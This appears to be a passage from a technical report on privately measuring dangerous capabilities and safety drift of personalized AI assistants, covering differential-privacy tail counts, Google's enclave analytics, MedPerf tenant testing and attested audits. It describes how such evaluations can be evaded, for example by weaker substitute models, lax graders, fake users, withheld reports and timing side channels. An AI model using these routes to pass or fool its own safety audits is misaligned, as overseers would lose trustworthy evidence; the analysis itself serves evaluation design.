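| Instances that refused 0–4, 5–9, 10–14, 15–20 | 0, 0, 33, 99,967 | 118, 760, 154, 98,968 |

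The clearest evidence is the number of instances that refused 13 or fewer requests. If every instance's refusal rate had fallen to 94.4% instead, about 7 instances would have refused that few. However, the assessor has to choose the cutoff in advance. If the affected group's refusal rate had fallen only to 80%, this cutoff would identify fewer than 90 of its 1,000 members.

A histogram doesn't depend on a single cutoff, and it shows roughly how far the affected instances have fallen. If devices report changes in score, as in Google's keyboard test, it can also separate instances that have become less safe from those that were always lax.

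An assessor who uses percentiles has to guess how small a group to look for. In this example, the 5th percentile doesn't move because the affected group makes up only 1% of the population. The standard deviation, which Oh and Bui use to measure fairness collapse, rises. It is easy to compute under secure aggregation, since each device only has to send its squared score along with its score. But it doesn't show whether a few instances changed a lot or many changed a little, or in which direction.

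### Releasing tail counts privately

Privacy noise need not hide the 1,002 instances in the tail, because noise added centrally doesn't grow with the population. At ε = 1, the group would be easy to detect even if forty releases shared the year's privacy budget. With noise added locally, it would be barely detectable in a single release.

For large populations, then, the masking that Oh and Bui describe comes mostly from reporting averages, and an operator could avoid it without weakening privacy. Whether a failure stands out from the noise depends on the number of affected instances rather than their share. Ten affected instances are enough to stand out from central noise at ε = 1. They make up 0.01% of a population of 100,000, but 1% of a tenant's 1,000 instances and 10% of a tenant's 100.

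### Small subgroups

A tail count doesn't show which instances have changed. To fix the problem, the operator would want to know whether the 1,000 have something in common, such as a language, a memory system or an occupation. A table of 50 countries by 40 occupations would have 2,000 cells, averaging 50 instances each, and many would contain far fewer.

An exact table would expose people. If Iceland had four network engineers and the table showed all four in the tail, anyone who knew that our engineer was one of them would learn her result. The operator could leave out every cell below a minimum size, much as Apple's emoji polls reveal a term only if hundreds of people use it. But a minimum of 100 would probably remove most of this table's cells. It might not protect the Icelandic engineers either, since a reader could subtract the published cells from a published total.

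The operator could instead publish every cell with central noise at ε = 1, as it would the buckets of a histogram. But with 2,000 cells, the noise would add five or more to about seven of them, and an assessor couldn't tell those cells from one with a real cluster of five dangerous instances. The noise in a group's average refusal rate would have a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points for a group of 1,000, but 7 points for a group of 20 and 28 points for a group of 5.

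A few large groups, chosen in advance, would work better. The experiments suggest dividing instances by language, memory system and whether they have an adapter. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest separating users whose memories match the subject of the test. A device could check for a match locally, but the label would be sensitive because it might reveal, for example, that a user has money troubles.

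The operator could also begin with ten regions and subdivide only those with many instances in the tail. Each new table would use more of the privacy budget, so the search would have to stop while the groups were still fairly large. It would never isolate the four engineers in Iceland, even if all four of their assistants had become dangerous.

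## Google's enclave systems for private analytics and training

An operator investigating a safety problem will be tempted to run one more query than it promised, so something has to enforce a promise to stop before the results single out a group as small as four engineers in Iceland. Google has built two systems that use enclaves to enforce such promises. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which Google announced in October 2025 and uses to learn what people do with AI features. Daly and colleagues describe its successor, from September 2026, which trains keyboard models. In both systems, devices upload the private data itself in encrypted form, and enclaves in Google's data centers process it.

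### One recording's path through the 2025 system

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones records and transcribes speech. Its developers wanted to know whether people use it for reminders, business meetings or something else, which requires analyzing the transcripts. Suppose a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting and dictates a reminder to call an insurance office.

Before uploading the transcript, the phone checks two entries in a transparency log, a public record that is hard to alter without anyone noticing. The first entry identifies the software of the *key service*, a group of enclaves that creates and holds the encryption keys. The phone also checks the hardware's signed evidence that the key service is running that software. The second entry identifies the *access policy*, a file listing the programs allowed to process the upload. Without a shared log, Google could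 show one phone a strict policy and another a lax one.

The phone then encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy and uploads both. The upload can stay in ordinary storage because Google can't read it. When an analyst starts a job, the job's programs load in other enclaves and request the decryption key from the key service. The key service compares each program's fingerprint and privacy settings with the policy and releases the key only if they match. The phone therefore has to check only one server, and it can go offline before the job begins.

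Inside an enclave, Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, reads each transcript and assigns it a topic such as "reminder". Another program counts the transcripts on each topic and adds central noise to the counts. Google receives only the noisy counts.

The key service also records which uploads each job has used, and a job has to update this record before its result can leave the enclaves in readable form. The record and the decryption keys are in the same database, which exists only in the enclaves' memory, so an operator that wiped the record to get a second answer from the same uploads would also destroy the keys. Cheu and colleagues' sample policy sets ε and δ and allows each upload to contribute to at most one result. An operator could write a promise to stop after a certain number of queries as a similar policy.

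*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports ε = 1 per user for the published chart of Recorder topics. Cheu and colleagues explain that the software treats each upload as its own privacy unit, so a developer who wants to protect users has to control how often their phones upload.

### Python programs in the 2026 system

The training system uses the same key service and log, but its access policy contains the full text of a Python program, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. One enclave runs the program and can pass work to other enclaves after checking what software they are running. Phones used to compute updates to the keyboard model and upload those updates. They now upload the encrypted training text, and the enclaves compute the updates.

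The record of past use has to survive crashes. Daly and colleagues describe a program that trains for 1,000 rounds and releases a model every ten. If it fails in round 206, a replacement may continue from a state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Starting earlier would let it release the model from round 200 again with fresh noise, and two noisy versions of the same result together reveal more than either does alone.

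The system does not check that a program protects privacy. The program's author has to add enough noise, and outsiders have to read the program to confirm it. An example in the paper's appendix shows why that review matters. It adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running sum before each release. If one person's data raises the sum by 1, about one in 21 releases will be a number that could not have appeared without that person's data. The example is meant to show how programs read data and release results, not how to add noise, but the enclaves would run it like any other program.

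A program can also load extra files at run time, such as settings or a processing step that its author wants to keep secret. These files do not appear in the log.

Daly and colleagues write that the programs can include evaluation as well as training, but their experiments are all on training.

### Whether an encrypted upload is an export

The network engineer might object that both systems would take her notes off her laptop. Whether this counts as exporting them depends on the definition. A definition from a 2019 workshop at Google required each participant's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", which makes an encrypted upload an export. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition based on control. The data may be on the device or in the cloud, as long as its owner controls which programs can use it and how well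 their results protect anonymity. Under this definition, an upload with a fixed access policy is not an export, because the operator can't read the data or use it in ways the policy doesn't allow.

The older definition matters to the engineer because it limits the damage if the protections fail. If her laptop runs the test and sends out a score, a failure reveals that score to the operator, whereas a failure after an upload may let the operator read her clients' secrets. Her contracts may also forbid her to send the notes anywhere, encrypted or not. The newer definition makes more sense for memory that has already left the device. In Google's planned memory for Private AI Compute, a user's encrypted database would already be in the data center, and a test in an enclave there would give one more program access to it.

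Google still applies the stricter standard to some data. It promises that content checked by SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, stays on the phone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a way to measure how well SafetyCore's classifiers work without breaking that promise. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server adds up the messages without decrypting any of them individually, even inside an enclave. Google plans to use this method to estimate the classifiers' true-positive rate, or recall. The engineer's laptop could use it to report that her assistant solved 17 of 20 exercises, but the laptop would have to run the exercises first.

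An operator that says it tested instances "without exporting user memory" could mean that the memory left the device or that only the score did, so its report should state which.

### Models and devices so far

The models that have run in these enclaves are far smaller than the models behind a capable agent. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's analytics jobs in June 2026 still ran entirely on ordinary processors, using Gemma 3 4B on up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. Speed and memory limits still made models of more than 20 billion parameters difficult to run. The keyboard models in the training system have at most 10 million parameters.

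If testing each instance took twenty intrusion exercises of fifty model calls each, a job of 100,000 calls would cover only 100 instances. That is probably too few to include a danger that occurs in one instance in a thousand. Google is working on support for faster chips, which would raise the limit.

Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a second model in the enclave could use people's real transcripts to rate Recorder's summaries. This proposal is the closest the analytics system comes to an evaluation. Like Google's 2019 keyboard test, it would measure how well a feature does what its users already ask of it.

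For an assessor, the most useful results so far are about coverage. Daly and colleagues compared the old and new methods on a Japanese keyboard model. In the old system, 35.5 million phones were available (plugged in, on wifi and sufficiently charged) at some point during 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for example because someone unplugged the phone.

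In the new system, phones only had to prepare and send an encrypted upload. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Interruptions were rare, and the vast majority of available phones that sent nothing had no suitable text.

The new system also used the phones more evenly. The training run in each system had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 places each, or 19.5 million places in total. In the old system, 8.5 million phones filled these places, so each phone took part more than twice on average, and phones that were often available were more likely to be selected. In the new system, each upload filled about one place on average. More even participation also reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. An English model trained in the new system used a third of the privacy budget of the model already in use, with no clear change in typing speed. It took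 three weeks to train instead of two months.

Dividing 17.8 million by 35.5 million would not give a response rate for the new system, because one figure covers six days and the other covers 38. Neither includes people who opted out or whose phones were never idle and charging. The comparison does show that many phones fail to finish when the on-device work is heavy. In the old system, 43% of the 15 million phones that received work never completed any, and that work was training a tiny model. Twenty agent exercises would be much harder to finish overnight.

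*Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu et al., 2026) describes a Google system that estimates transport emissions from the location histories of people who have opted in. Each phone runs a small database query and sends only trimmed totals, such as the distance its owner cycled in a city that week. The system computed more than 4 million statistics over more than 500 million devices, at ε = 2 per device per week. Lighter tasks and better scheduling raised the share of devices it reached from 49% to 93%. It does not use enclaves, so users have to trust Google not to inspect individual totals while the server adds them up.

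A capability test can't easily keep users' memory on the device and also reach many instances. If the exercises run on the device, many devices will drop out, and probably not at random, since old and busy machines are more likely to fail. Uploading the memory to an enclave should reach more instances, but only among people willing to upload it.

### Verified privacy and valid measurement

Anyone can check that Google's analytics system adds the promised noise, but it is much harder to check that the underlying numbers are meaningful. Cheu and colleagues note that neither their privacy proof nor their access policy has to specify what the model does with each upload before the counting starts. Google supplies the model's weights and prompt at run time.

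The reason is mathematical. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the uploads, *f* whatever the model does to each one, and *A* the program that limits each result's influence, adds them up and applies noise. The published result is

$$M(x_1,\dots,x_n)=A\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

Removing one upload removes one input to *A*. If *A* is differentially private for all possible inputs, then *M* is too, for any *f* that handles each upload separately. Google's software therefore gives Gemma one upload at a time and resets it completely after each one. If anything from one upload remained while the model read the next, one person's words could affect many of the inputs to *A*.

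The privacy proof would still hold if *f* ignored the transcript and always returned "business meeting". In a capability test, *f* runs the exercises and scores them, so an operator could use a weak model, a broken tool or a grader that fails everything, and the enclaves would still produce valid evidence that the histogram protected everyone's privacy.

Lagzdin and Ramage treat this freedom as an advantage because developers can change the prompt often without weakening the privacy guarantee. This helps a team exploring how people use an app. But if an operator changes the grader's prompt between March and June, an assessor can't tell whether a rise in scores came from the instances or the grader.

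Anthropic's private analysis produced some misleading results without any bad intent. Anthropic (2026) let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 real conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only summaries and totals. They had tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the Claude conversations. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

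Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed all answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Questions that require an answer for every conversation are especially risky. If asked about users' attitudes toward running, Claude might infer from a request for a book recommendation that the user prefers sitting still and therefore dislikes running. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in nearly all of them. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option and advises against using the summaries to estimate how common a harm is.

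An automatic grader of intrusion exercises could make the same kind of mistake. If its only labels are "solved" and "failed", it will record a crash or a refusal as a failure, and a group of instances whose software kept crashing would look safe.

### A policy for a capability test

To make the measurement as checkable as the privacy, an access policy would have to fix everything that can change a score:

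| Part of the test | What could happen if the operator were free to change it |
|---|---|
| Model weights and version | The enclave tests a weaker model than people use |
| Retrieval, tools and permissions | The model never sees the stored notes, so the test measures the released model |
| Exercises, time limits and number of attempts | Scores fall because the test became harder or the time shorter |
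| Scoring program, or grader and its prompt | A stricter grader lowers every score |
| Rule for choosing instances | Heavy users drop out of the sample |
| Treatment of crashes and refusals | Broken runs count as evidence of safety |
| Score ranges in the histogram | A wide top range hides how capable the best instances are |

Google's 2025 policy fixes only one of these, the histogram's categories, and only in some jobs. The 2026 design could fix most of them, because the policy includes the whole Python program. Publishing the exercises in the policy would spoil them, but the program could instead contain a fingerprint of the exercise file and stop if the file it loads at run time doesn't match. Outsiders could then confirm, without seeing the exercises, that every instance received the same ones. The same method would work for the model's weights, which are too large to include in a policy.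 However, extra files pass through the operator unencrypted, so an assessor who wanted to hide the exercises from the operator would need a separate encrypted connection to the enclave.

The limit on reusing uploads would make the measurement more reliable as well as protect privacy, because an operator that disliked a result could not rerun the test on the same instances until chance produced a better one. The operator could still collect new uploads and try again, so an assessor should count the policies for such tests in the log and ask for the result of each.

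Each upload is tied to its policy, so fixing more details in the policy makes the system less flexible. After a model update, the operator would have to publish a new policy and collect everyone's memory again, which may be burdensome for companies that update their assistants every few weeks.

Even a complete policy covers only what happens after the upload. If the software on the engineer's laptop sent last month's notes and left out her saved procedures, every check in the data center would still pass, but her instance would score too low. The test devices with a planted firewall procedure would help reveal the omission, because their scores would not rise.

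### Weaknesses outside the guarantee

Both systems depend on assumptions about hardware that outsiders can't fully check. An enclave hides the contents of memory, but an operator can still observe the length of encrypted data, how long programs run and which parts of memory they use. These indirect sources of information are called *side channels*. Neither system fully prevents leaks through them, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new ones. Timing could be a serious leak in a capability test because the operator can see which encrypted upload an enclave is working on. If the engineer's assistant gets past the firewall in ten minutes, and most instances use the full hour and fail, the operator could infer her result from the running time. Running every exercise for the full hour would close this leak but use much more computing time.

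An operator could also invent users. Suppose it wants to know whether Alice's data falls into one group or two, the second of which is embarrassing. It mixes her upload with 82 invented ones that fall into one group and 17 that fall into two. If, to set its noise, the software then computes the exact 83rd percentile of the number of groups per upload, the result is Alice's number. Cheu and colleagues use this example to explain why their system adds noise even when choosing its own settings. With noise at every step, Alice's privacy guarantee holds even if all the other users are fake.

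Fake users could still distort the measurement. If an operator added 100,000 invented instances with empty memories to 100,000 real ones, the measured share of dangerous instances would fall by half. If the program tested a random sample of uploads, about half of the sample would be fake. The key service can check programs, but it can't verify that an upload came from a real person's device, so an assessor would need other evidence.

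Deletion is best-effort. The key service erases old keys after a set time, such as 30 days, and nobody can decrypt the uploads without them. But the service relies on the operator's clock. Phones stop uploading if the clock is badly wrong in either direction, so an operator that is still collecting data has a reason to keep it accurate. An operator that has finished collecting has less reason to, and outsiders can't verify that the service erased the keys on time.

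Finally, users have to trust the company that makes the chips. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which set out the design behind both systems, argues that privacy fails only if the hardware's guarantees fail and someone running the platform exploits the failure. It excludes attacks by people with physical access to the machines, on the grounds that these require great sophistication and have no known remedy. Google has that access in its own data centers. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and do not collude, which is plausible while Google relies on AMD and Intel. But Tandon lists Google's own TPU chips among the options for running larger models, and if these were used, the operator would have designed part of the hardware that is supposed to protect user data from it.

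### Summaries of real use

AI companies have built other private systems to find out how people use chatbots. *Clio* (2024) first described Anthropic Insights, the tool used in Anthropic's pilot. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The software groups similar descriptions and drops groups that are too small, and a model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group. These protections come with no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of the system that it can leak private details, although outside auditors could not identify any users from the pilot's data.

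*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) added differential privacy to this approach. The system groups conversations with a noisy algorithm, picks keywords for each group from noisy counts, and gives only those keywords to the model that writes the summary. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names. But the summaries lose detail, because the model has to guess from the keywords what the conversations were about.

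*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. It turns these questions into columns of a table, such as the user's task and the topic, and sorts each conversation into categories and subcategories. It then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics, protected by differential privacy. Analysts can keep querying this table without using more of the privacy budget.

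At ε = 1, an AI agent using SHIP's table answered 63% of test questions about WildChat correctly. It answered 45% with a simpler table based on Google's 2025 method and 6% with Urania's summaries. The comparison favors SHIP because Liu and colleagues designed Urania for open-ended exploration, not specific statistical questions. Raising ε to 10 didn't help (the accuracies were 59%, 45% and 7%), so most of the errors must have come from something other than privacy noise, such as missing categories or wrongly sorted conversations.

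Two of SHIP's weaknesses would matter for safety. Noisy counting misses rare categories, so the system uses a model to suggest what else might be in the data, and an unusual danger may appear only if the model suggests it. SHIP also did badly at recovering the order of topics in long conversations, because there are so many possible sequences and each is rare. It may have the same problem with intrusions, which are also long sequences of steps.

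All three systems describe how people used an assistant, while a capability test measures what the assistant could do. The engineer's copy may have had its firewall procedure for months while she asked it only about routine maintenance, so a usage summary would count her among thousands of network administrators. Conversely, a large group of conversations about breaking into networks would show that many people had asked for help, but not whether the help worked.

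Usage summaries could still help an assessor decide which tests to write first. If they showed that many people use their assistants for network maintenance, the assessor could reasonably start by testing whether the memories built up in that work also help with intrusion.

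## MedPerf and testing inside tenant environments

Nobody on the user's side checks the programs in Google's enclaves before each run or the results afterwards, and few phone owners could review a Python program. Hospitals and banks employ people who can review such programs. MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, gives hospital staff several chances to refuse. The engineering consortium MLCommons develops the platform. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton et al., 2023) explains that hospitals receive trained models, test them on their own patients' data and send back only the scores.

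### Who approves what

A benchmark committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patient representatives, designs each test. It chooses the medical task, the kinds of patients to include, the rules for labeling their data and the metrics. It also supplies three *containers*, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. One prepares a hospital's data, one holds an example model, and one calculates the scores. Researchers and companies submit their own models as containers. A MedPerf administrator must approve the benchmark, and the committee approves each model and dataset that joins it.

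A hospital first runs the preparation container, which converts its scans to a common format, checks for corrupted files and computes summary statistics. After a compatibility test, the hospital's staff download the models, review them for safety and approve the run. The models don't need a network connection while they run, so it is easier to tell exactly what they produced. The scoring container compares their predictions with the hospital's labels and writes a results file, which stays at the hospital until someone there approves the upload. The central server stores the results and a record of which models ran on which datasets, but no patient data or model code.

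In RANO's *Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)*, a guide for hospitals in a brain tumor study, staff manually confirm the upload of a dataset's fingerprint and statistics, then the compatibility results, and then each model's scores separately. With 100 records, the compatibility test takes about 10 hours and the remaining models take about 33 hours. *FeTS Challenge Task 2 Workflows*, a planning page from June 2022, includes an optional review to check that results contain no leaked information.

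### The tumor segmentation challenge

Karargyris and colleagues ran four pilot studies, on brain tumors, the pancreas, stages of surgery and models in the cloud. In the first two, a public dataset stood in for each data owner, so these pilots tested the software but not whether hospitals would consent. Only the surgery pilot used private data.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge was a more realistic trial. In its 2022 edition, 41 models outlined brain tumors in scans of 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents, according to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed no training data. The main metric was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for identical outlines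 and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Two experts' outlines of the same tumor typically score about 0.83.

The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did worse at several others and failed on individual patients, even at hospitals that had helped train it. Among the best models, scores varied much more between institutions than between models. This is only indirect evidence about AI agents, but it suggests that a good result at one tenant may not hold at another.

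Some of the errors were in the expert outlines used as the answer key. After the challenge, an organizer reviewed the outlines for 1,201 patients whose data the institutions could share and found major errors in 125 of them (10.4%). Removing these cases didn't change the results significantly. Sorting patients by how far a leading model disagreed with the expert would have sped up the search, since the fifth with the most disagreement contained 54% of the errors. A capability test with fixed exercises avoids this problem because the assessor writes the answers. The problem would return if each bank's staff wrote questions about their own documents.

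Setting up the software took several weeks of emails, video calls and shared log files, but running all 41 models on 100 patients took only 86 hours with one graphics processor. Five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because of incompatible graphics hardware.

MedPerf has since become easier to use. By August 2024, 51 institutions had registered data for a follow-up study, according to MLCommons. In a later part of that study, seven sites used a new browser interface to test a model on 1,568 scans. The lead investigator, Evan Calabrese, reported no significant delays for technical support (MLCommons, undated). The competition is moving away from live sites. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2027 edition that will evaluate entries in a simulator, where each "site" is a portion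 of the data. A simulator makes comparisons of methods fairer, but it can't show whether staff at a real hospital would approve the test or get it to run.

### How tenants differ from phones

All 32 institutions returned results for at least some models, whereas 43% of the phones that received work in Google's older training system never completed any. Hospitals have powerful computers that can run for days and named employees who can restart a failed job or explain an odd result. However, the benchmark committee recruits willing participants, often ones that already have agreements with the organizers. Tenants that agree to a safety test may likewise be more careful than those that don't.

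MedPerf relies on contracts for some of the protection that cryptography provides on phones. Its 2023 version had no technical safeguard for a model's weights once a hospital received them, but its standard terms could prohibit reverse engineering. Karargyris and colleagues hoped that a shared template would replace data agreements that often take months to negotiate. They left techniques such as differential privacy to data and model owners.

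Tenants are also easier to identify than phones. Zenk and colleagues give each institution a number instead of a name, but publish its scores beside its patient count. Anyone who knows how many patients a hospital contributed, whether its own staff or a rival, could probably find its row.

### Protecting whole tenants

Suppose 20 banks use an operator's assistant, each with its own adapter and document library, and an assessor wants to know how many of the 20 assistants exceed a threshold on the intrusion exercises. If the privacy unit is the tenant, one bank can change the count by 1. At ε = 1, Laplace noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, exactly as it did for 100,000 personal instances. That was negligible among 100,000, but among 20 it is

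$$\frac{\sqrt2/\varepsilon}{20}\approx\frac{1.4}{20}=7\ \text{percentage points}.$$

If six banks (30%) exceed the threshold, the published figure will be between 15% and 45% about 95% of the time. Spreading the same privacy budget over forty releases a year would raise the standard deviation to 57 banks, nearly three times the total number of banks. If the banks didn't trust anyone to add the noise centrally and each randomized its own answer, even a single release at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

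Testing more instances inside each bank doesn't help. If every bank has 1,000 employees with separate memories, one bank can change the count of dangerous instances by 1,000. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1,414 in a population of 20,000, which is again 7 percentage points. Tenants of unequal size make the problem worse. The training sites in Tang and colleagues' data have between 4 and 542 cases, so the noise added to a count of cases would need a standard deviation of about 770 to hide the largest site. The operator could cap each site's contribution, but the count would then leave out most of the extra cases at large sites.

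Publishing the exact totals would be more accurate but would expose the banks. If only one bank is in the top score range and it knows that it solved 17 of 20 exercises, it can recognize the entry as its own. The other 19 banks know that the entry isn't theirs, so a few of them could share what they know and narrow down which bank it belongs to.

### Protecting records inside each tenant

Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, argue that applying differential privacy to each participant as a whole makes sense for phones, because each phone corresponds to one person, but may not suit a group of 2 to 100 hospitals or banks that each hold many people's records. They propose protecting individual records instead and letting each institution set its own privacy parameter, epsilon. They study training, but the choice between protecting whole participants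 and protecting individual records also applies to test scores.

Suppose a model fails on 90 of a hospital's 500 patients, or 18%. One patient can change the number of failures by only 1, so the noise needed to mask any one patient's result adds an error of about 0.3 percentage points. The hospital can publish an accurate failure rate without revealing much about any patient. But everyone learns that the hospital's rate is about 18%, which might point to an old scanner or careless labeling. For all 500 records together, the generic privacy bound is 500 times epsilon, so the hospital itself has practically no protection.

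Combining the tenants' results partly hides each one, but comparing totals before and after a tenant joins or leaves can show roughly what that tenant reported. If 19 banks report 140 dangerous instances in total, and the total rises to 1,040 after a twentieth bank joins, nearly everyone will suspect the newcomer, even if noise changes each total by one or two instances.

Record-level protection also works badly when a whole company shares one assistant. A scan affects only its own patient's result, but one document in a shared library could affect the result of every exercise. For example, a manual on getting administrator access might raise the assistant's score from 2 to 17. To protect any single document, the noise would have to cover a change of up to 20 exercises, so its standard deviation would be 28 on a test scored out of 20.

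| Privacy unit | Published figure | Noise at ε = 1 (standard deviation) | Exposure of the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Share of 20 tenants over the threshold | 7 percentage points | Limited by the guarantee |
| One employee's instance | Share of a tenant's 1,000 instances over the threshold | 0.14 percentage points | Its overall rate is public |
| One document in a shared library | A tenant's score out of 20 | 28 exercises | Limited, but the score is useless |

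Averaging the scores of all 20 banks would reduce the last figure to 1.4 exercises out of 20, or 7 percentage points. Protecting whole tenants adds the same amount of noise, so choosing the document as the unit would gain nothing. The second row assumes that each employee's memory affects only that employee's instance. If employees also write documents for the shared library, removing one person's data could change everybody's score.

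An impressive technique may still offer a weak privacy guarantee. Liu and Smith's prize-winning system for forecasting infections used an epsilon above 500, which they described as giving empirical protection rather than a rigorous guarantee. If each tenant sets its own epsilon, an assessor should ask for every tenant's value.

### Testing a bank's assistant

MedPerf sends the model to the data. A bank's assistant, adapter and documents are already in the bank's environment, so the assessor would only need to send the exercises and the scoring program. The assessor would act as the benchmark committee, and the bank's staff would approve the code before it ran in their environment. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which an algorithm needs consensus approval before it can run at any participating hospital.

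The review lets staff read the exercises, so they can also remove incriminating documents or prepare the assistant for the test. *MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, addresses a similar problem by giving each user a random selection of questions and keeping the correct answers on its own server. Users can run their model locally but have to upload its predictions for scoring, which would be risky for a bank because the assistant's answers might quote internal documents. Intrusion exercises could instead create a new hidden password for each run and check locally whether the assistant found it. The bank's staff could then read the program without learning the password.

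As on a laptop, the test should run on a temporary copy of the data, here the bank's memory and document index, and have no way to write to the live versions. Unlike a tumor model, which only produces an outline, an agent can send emails and move money, so the test software should simulate email, payments and the target network while giving the assistant the same permissions as the real systems. The bank should also check its ordinary chat logging, because a company search tool might index the test transcripts and later feed them back to the assistant. The bank can record a fingerprint of the copy, as MedPerf does for datasets, so that both sides can later agree on what the assessor tested.

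This would take a lot of computing, but no more than hospitals have managed. Running 20 one-hour exercises twice, once with the bank's documents and adapter and once without them, would take 40 hours.

The outgoing report should be small enough for a person to inspect. A whole-number score from 0 to 20 has 21 possible values, so it can carry at most 4.4 bits of information. A score with fifteen decimal places could carry about 50 bits, enough for a malicious scoring program to leak an eight-letter password in what looks to a reviewer like an ordinary number.

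Data can leak more easily through log files. When a MedPerf run fails, RANO asks staff to email their logs to the support team, and the FeTS organizers also relied on shared logs to fix problems. An agent's log could contain whole passages from the bank's documents. The bank should inspect logs as carefully as results, or give the support team only predefined error codes.

Letting tenants approve their results also lets them hide bad ones. If six of the 20 banks exceed the threshold and three of those six withhold their reports, the measured share falls from 30% to 3 of 17, or 18%. The banks could approve the report's format after a trial run with made-up scores, and agree by contract to send the real report unless it contained leaked information. The assessor would then publish the number of reports that never arrived. If the test covers employees' personal instances, the bank's reviewers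 should see only totals, since an employee might otherwise have to explain a high score to their manager.

### MedPerf in the cloud

In August 2026, MedPerf became available in secure enclaves on Google's cloud. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that neither the participating institutions nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test. The system runs on Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which can handle much larger models than the ordinary processors behind Google's private analytics. It also hides the model's weights from the hospitals, which the 2023 design did not. But staff can't review code they can't see, so they have to trust whoever approved it and the hardware's evidence that the approved version is running.

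MLCommons has also built a proof of concept that replaces some manual approvals with rules. A hospital would place its data in an enclave and attach a usage policy, and software would enforce the policy whenever someone requested a test. A bank might use a similar policy to permit one intrusion test per quarter and release only a score range. Automating approvals would save work, but nobody would review an unusual request before the test ran.

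These systems test medical models on hospitals' data. They are precedents for the approval process and the computing, but not for testing what a company's assistant can do with the company's documents and permissions.

The tumor researchers who use the cloud version have found large differences between sites. Mitchell reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. If 19 institutions were at 95% and one at 63%, the average would be 93.4%, and tenant-level noise of 7 percentage points would hide the drop. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from November 2026, describes both differential privacy and site-specific reporting as necessary, but with so few sites it is hard to publish results that have both. The banks could instead agree by contract to give the assessor their exact scores in confidence and publish only a noisy total. The assessor could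 then contact a bank whose assistant had become dangerous, which would be impossible with an anonymous phone.

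## Safety benchmarks run in attested hardware or with cryptographic proofs

A bank that gives an assessor its exact score in confidence could still have used an easier test, or tested a weaker assistant than the one its staff use. Two techniques can give the assessor evidence that the bank did neither. An enclave can run the test and sign the result, or the model's owner can attach a mathematical proof that the model produced the answers. Researchers developed both for models that are the same for every user, and applying them to an assistant with a year of one person's notes is harder.

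### What an attested audit signs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a developer that wants to keep its weights secret and an auditor that wants to keep its test secret.

1. The enclave starts from public software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the public key together with a fingerprint of the software.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and the fingerprint. The developer then encrypts and uploads the model, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and scoring code.
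3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest of the system. The scoring code outputs one overall result.
4. The enclave computes fingerprints of the model and the test, and the hardware signs them. The enclave publishes the signed statement and the result in a public log, then shuts down.

If *M* is the model, *T* the test, *R* the result and *H* the function that computes fingerprints, the log should contain

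$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{software}),\,H(M),\,H(T),\,R\big).$$

Schnabl and colleagues write that the statement ties *R* to the model and the test, but their pseudocode leaves *R* out of the signed values. An implementer who copied the pseudocode would let a dishonest operator swap in a different score.

To check the statement, the assessor confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware, rebuilds the public software to see whether its fingerprint matches, and compares *H*(*T*) with the fingerprint of the agreed test. But the assessor has never seen the weights, so the fingerprint *H*(*M*) alone can't show whether the developer submitted its real product or a safer model.

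In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a second enclave answers users' prompts, and it shuts down if its model's fingerprint doesn't match the audited model's. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the fingerprint and the audit score, so a user who gets a dangerous answer can prove to a regulator which model produced it.

### Time and money

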